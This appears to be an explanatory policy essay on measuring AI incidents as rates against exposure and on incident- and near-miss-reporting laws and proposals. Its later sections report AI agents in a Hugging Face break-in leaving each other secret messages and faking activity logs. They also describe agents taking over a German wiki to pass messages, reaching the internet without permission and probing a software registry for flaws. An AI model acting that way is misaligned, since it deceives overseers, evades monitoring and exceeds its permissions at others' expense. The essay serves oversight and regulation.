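Public-health agencies have a similar problem, because the number of confirmed cases of a disease depends on how many people are infected, how many get tested and how quickly laboratories report. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt the agencies' methods to the AI Incident Database, using self-driving cars and deepfakes as test cases.

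One adjustment was for reporting delay. Self-driving car incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, but a few very late reports account for much of that. The delay curve the researchers fitted has a median of about 17 days and implies that about 59% of incidents are reported within 30 days. If the database had six incidents from a particular week 30 days later, an analyst would therefore estimate that about ten had happened.

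They also needed an exposure proxy, a measurable quantity that should rise and fall with exposure. For self-driving cars, they used the miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they used GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

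California's records also allowed a rare check on the database. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for a delay of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

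The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the state's records. The two agreed in 15.3% of months. Since chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

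Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Here the result is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Using the database to judge which phase self-driving cars were in would have worked little better than guessing.

The test was somewhat unfair to the database. It had no incidents at all in 54% of the months, which put those months in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state's records never fell into that phase, so the two could not have agreed in more than 46% of months. Leaving out the empty months would raise kappa to roughly 0.15, which is still poor. The database also includes some incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's programme would generally not cover. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but reports results for 85.)

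From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so dividing by miles supports this inference less than the paper suggests.

They argue that experts can learn more by reading the database's reports than by counting them. They used the reports to identify Waymo's start in California, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious accident in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test.

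For deepfakes, the analysis found a single lasting change, in March 2022. Incidents stayed above the level expected from the stars and searches for the next 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. The date held up when the researchers varied their assumptions, including how quickly the weight given to stars declines. They link the change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, too late to have caused it.

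The exposure proxy is also weak, because people can star a program without using it, and someone can make thousands of fakes with a commercial app that has no stars. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their deepfake results describe patterns of reporting and do not measure risk per use. They also relied partly on judgement when they labelled the period since 2022 "endemic unmitigated", since it would have been "endemic mitigated" under their own six-phase rules.

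### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases only to set a lower bound on harm. They estimate exposure and the number of harmful events from other sources, then compare how fast each has grown. When exposure is rising, they call the trend "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. Two more categories cover falling exposure, and a fifth, "unclassifiable", covers cases where the evidence is too weak.

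Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to an estimate of all American chatbot users, which grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's published test results to estimate the share of bad responses, which the results implied was about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year.

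| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, but a conversation in 2025 was about half as likely to go badly, so the result is classed as "mitigating".

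The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI's test used especially challenging conversations. This affects the trend less if the test exaggerated the problem equally in both years. Another assumption is that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots had not improved at all, about 5.3 million conversations (44%) would have gone badly, which is still below the 60% that went badly in 2024.

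The researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "unclassifiable" at 32% and "escalating" at 10%. These figures do not seem to follow from the stated method and margins of error, which should give about 82%, 4% and 14%.

A bad response also does not always lead to injury, because the person may ignore the chatbot or get help elsewhere. The 4 million conversations are therefore closer to a combined count of near misses and failures.

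The method worked less well for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. Those failed attempts are near misses, so the data omit most of the events that a near-miss rate would count.

### What the laws require when nobody is hurt

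Companies know far more about such events than journalists do, but the laws rarely require them to report an event that harmed nobody. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced AI models and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
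- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last can apply when there is no harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. An earlier version of the law covered more hacking incidents, but lawmakers limited these to cases with physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

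California's frontier model disclosure law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what a report must contain: the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The list does not include how much the model was used. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Large developers must also regularly send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These assessments would be a natural place to state how many runs the developers' agents complete.

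New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. A 2025 version of the bill would have covered events with only the potential for serious harm.

The European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences.

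The code and the act also require some developers to keep collecting and analysing data after they release a product. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither specifies how to analyse the data, so companies could comply without calculating a rate.

### One break-in under two sets of rules

At a hearing in August 2026, a California official said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the law's clause on deception could have applied.

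It arguably did. Investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not cover their deception. But the deception would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law leaves room to disagree about whether it did.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the duty to report applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also points to an exemption for pre-market testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,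 reports that the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic in October and that lawyers disagreed about how far the act reaches.

Official counts would therefore show one incident in Europe and none in California for the same event. The EU count may also be incomplete. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent researchers say the agents looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI says it could not confirm this. It filed no formal report on the case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

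News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not filed a report, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the European Commission had confirmed receiving one. In both cases, outside researchers had to discover what the agents were doing, and a law that requires companies to report known incidents does not produce reports of those their monitors miss.

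Even complete reports would not allow a regulator to compare companies unless they also stated how many runs each company's agents had completed.

### Proposals for near-miss reporting

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI, unlike established high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Even actual incidents are not commonly reported. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

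Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, look for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. In these industries, reporting is usually mandatory for severe harm and voluntary for near misses. Wei and Heim recommend that governments and industry bodies consider near-miss reporting for AI, and they find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

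Voluntary reporting does not always work, however. NASA's system for aviation has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. When the American rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that participation could be similarly low in AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions help run some of the aviation programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

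GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes making near-miss reporting mandatory, extending reporting to training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses. Under such rules, OpenAI might have had to report in May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, about two months before the break-in.

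Deciding which near misses companies should report is difficult. If companies reported every alert and blocked command separately, officials would have little time to read the important ones. Wei and Heim warn that too low a reporting threshold would swamp the system, but they also show that companies exploit vague or narrow thresholds. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

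*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, urges New York to look beyond the largest developers. A company that publishes a model's weights often cannot see how others use it, so the memo argues that reporting should also cover other businesses in the supply chain. It proposes common standards for reports and infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

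| Proposal | Near misses | Would it collect exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Usually voluntary, and without punishment | Not among their seven design choices |
| GovAI | Mandatory | Not among its seven recommendations |
| Matias and Zhang | Cheaper reporting and common standards for all incidents | Not among their main proposals |
| Abraham and colleagues | Legal protection or credit for companies that disclose them | Yes, although they do not specify the units |

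Some of the other proposals could be extended to include exposure. GovAI proposes rules on what data developers must preserve, and these rules could require a log of the number of runs and what each agent could access. Wei and Heim mention a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. A regulator needs this kind of detection probability as well as the exposure.

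### Could a duty to report discourage looking?

A company that must report every incident it finds has a reason not to search hard. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and disclosed what it found. It might have searched fewer if every discovery had brought a fine or a lawsuit. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a related incentive to avoid reporting incidents.

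The evidence for this objection is mostly about companies that avoid reporting what they already know. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that gave American regulators confusing answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled cars for the defect it had denied. Wei and Heim also cite evidence in favour of mandatory reporting. Rules requiring companies to report data breaches to state officials reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

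One remedy is to shield companies that report early from some penalties, and GovAI proposes trying such safe harbours. The European Commission has taken a smaller step by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Collecting exposure data would also reduce the advantage companies gain by reviewing fewer of their runs. Suppose two companies each complete 10 million runs, and 40 of each company's runs involve a serious near miss. One company reviews a random tenth of its runs and finds four. The other reviews all of them and finds 40. If they report only the counts, the company that reviewed everything looks ten times as dangerous. If they also report how many runs they reviewed, both have a rate of four per million, and the regulator can see which company reviewed more.

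A careless review would still produce a misleadingly low rate, so a regulator would need to test the reviewers with planted cases. It would also have to choose a suitable unit of exposure, which for break-ins could be the number of runs with internet access. California already has a similar requirement for companies that test self-driving cars, which must report their miles as well as their collisions.
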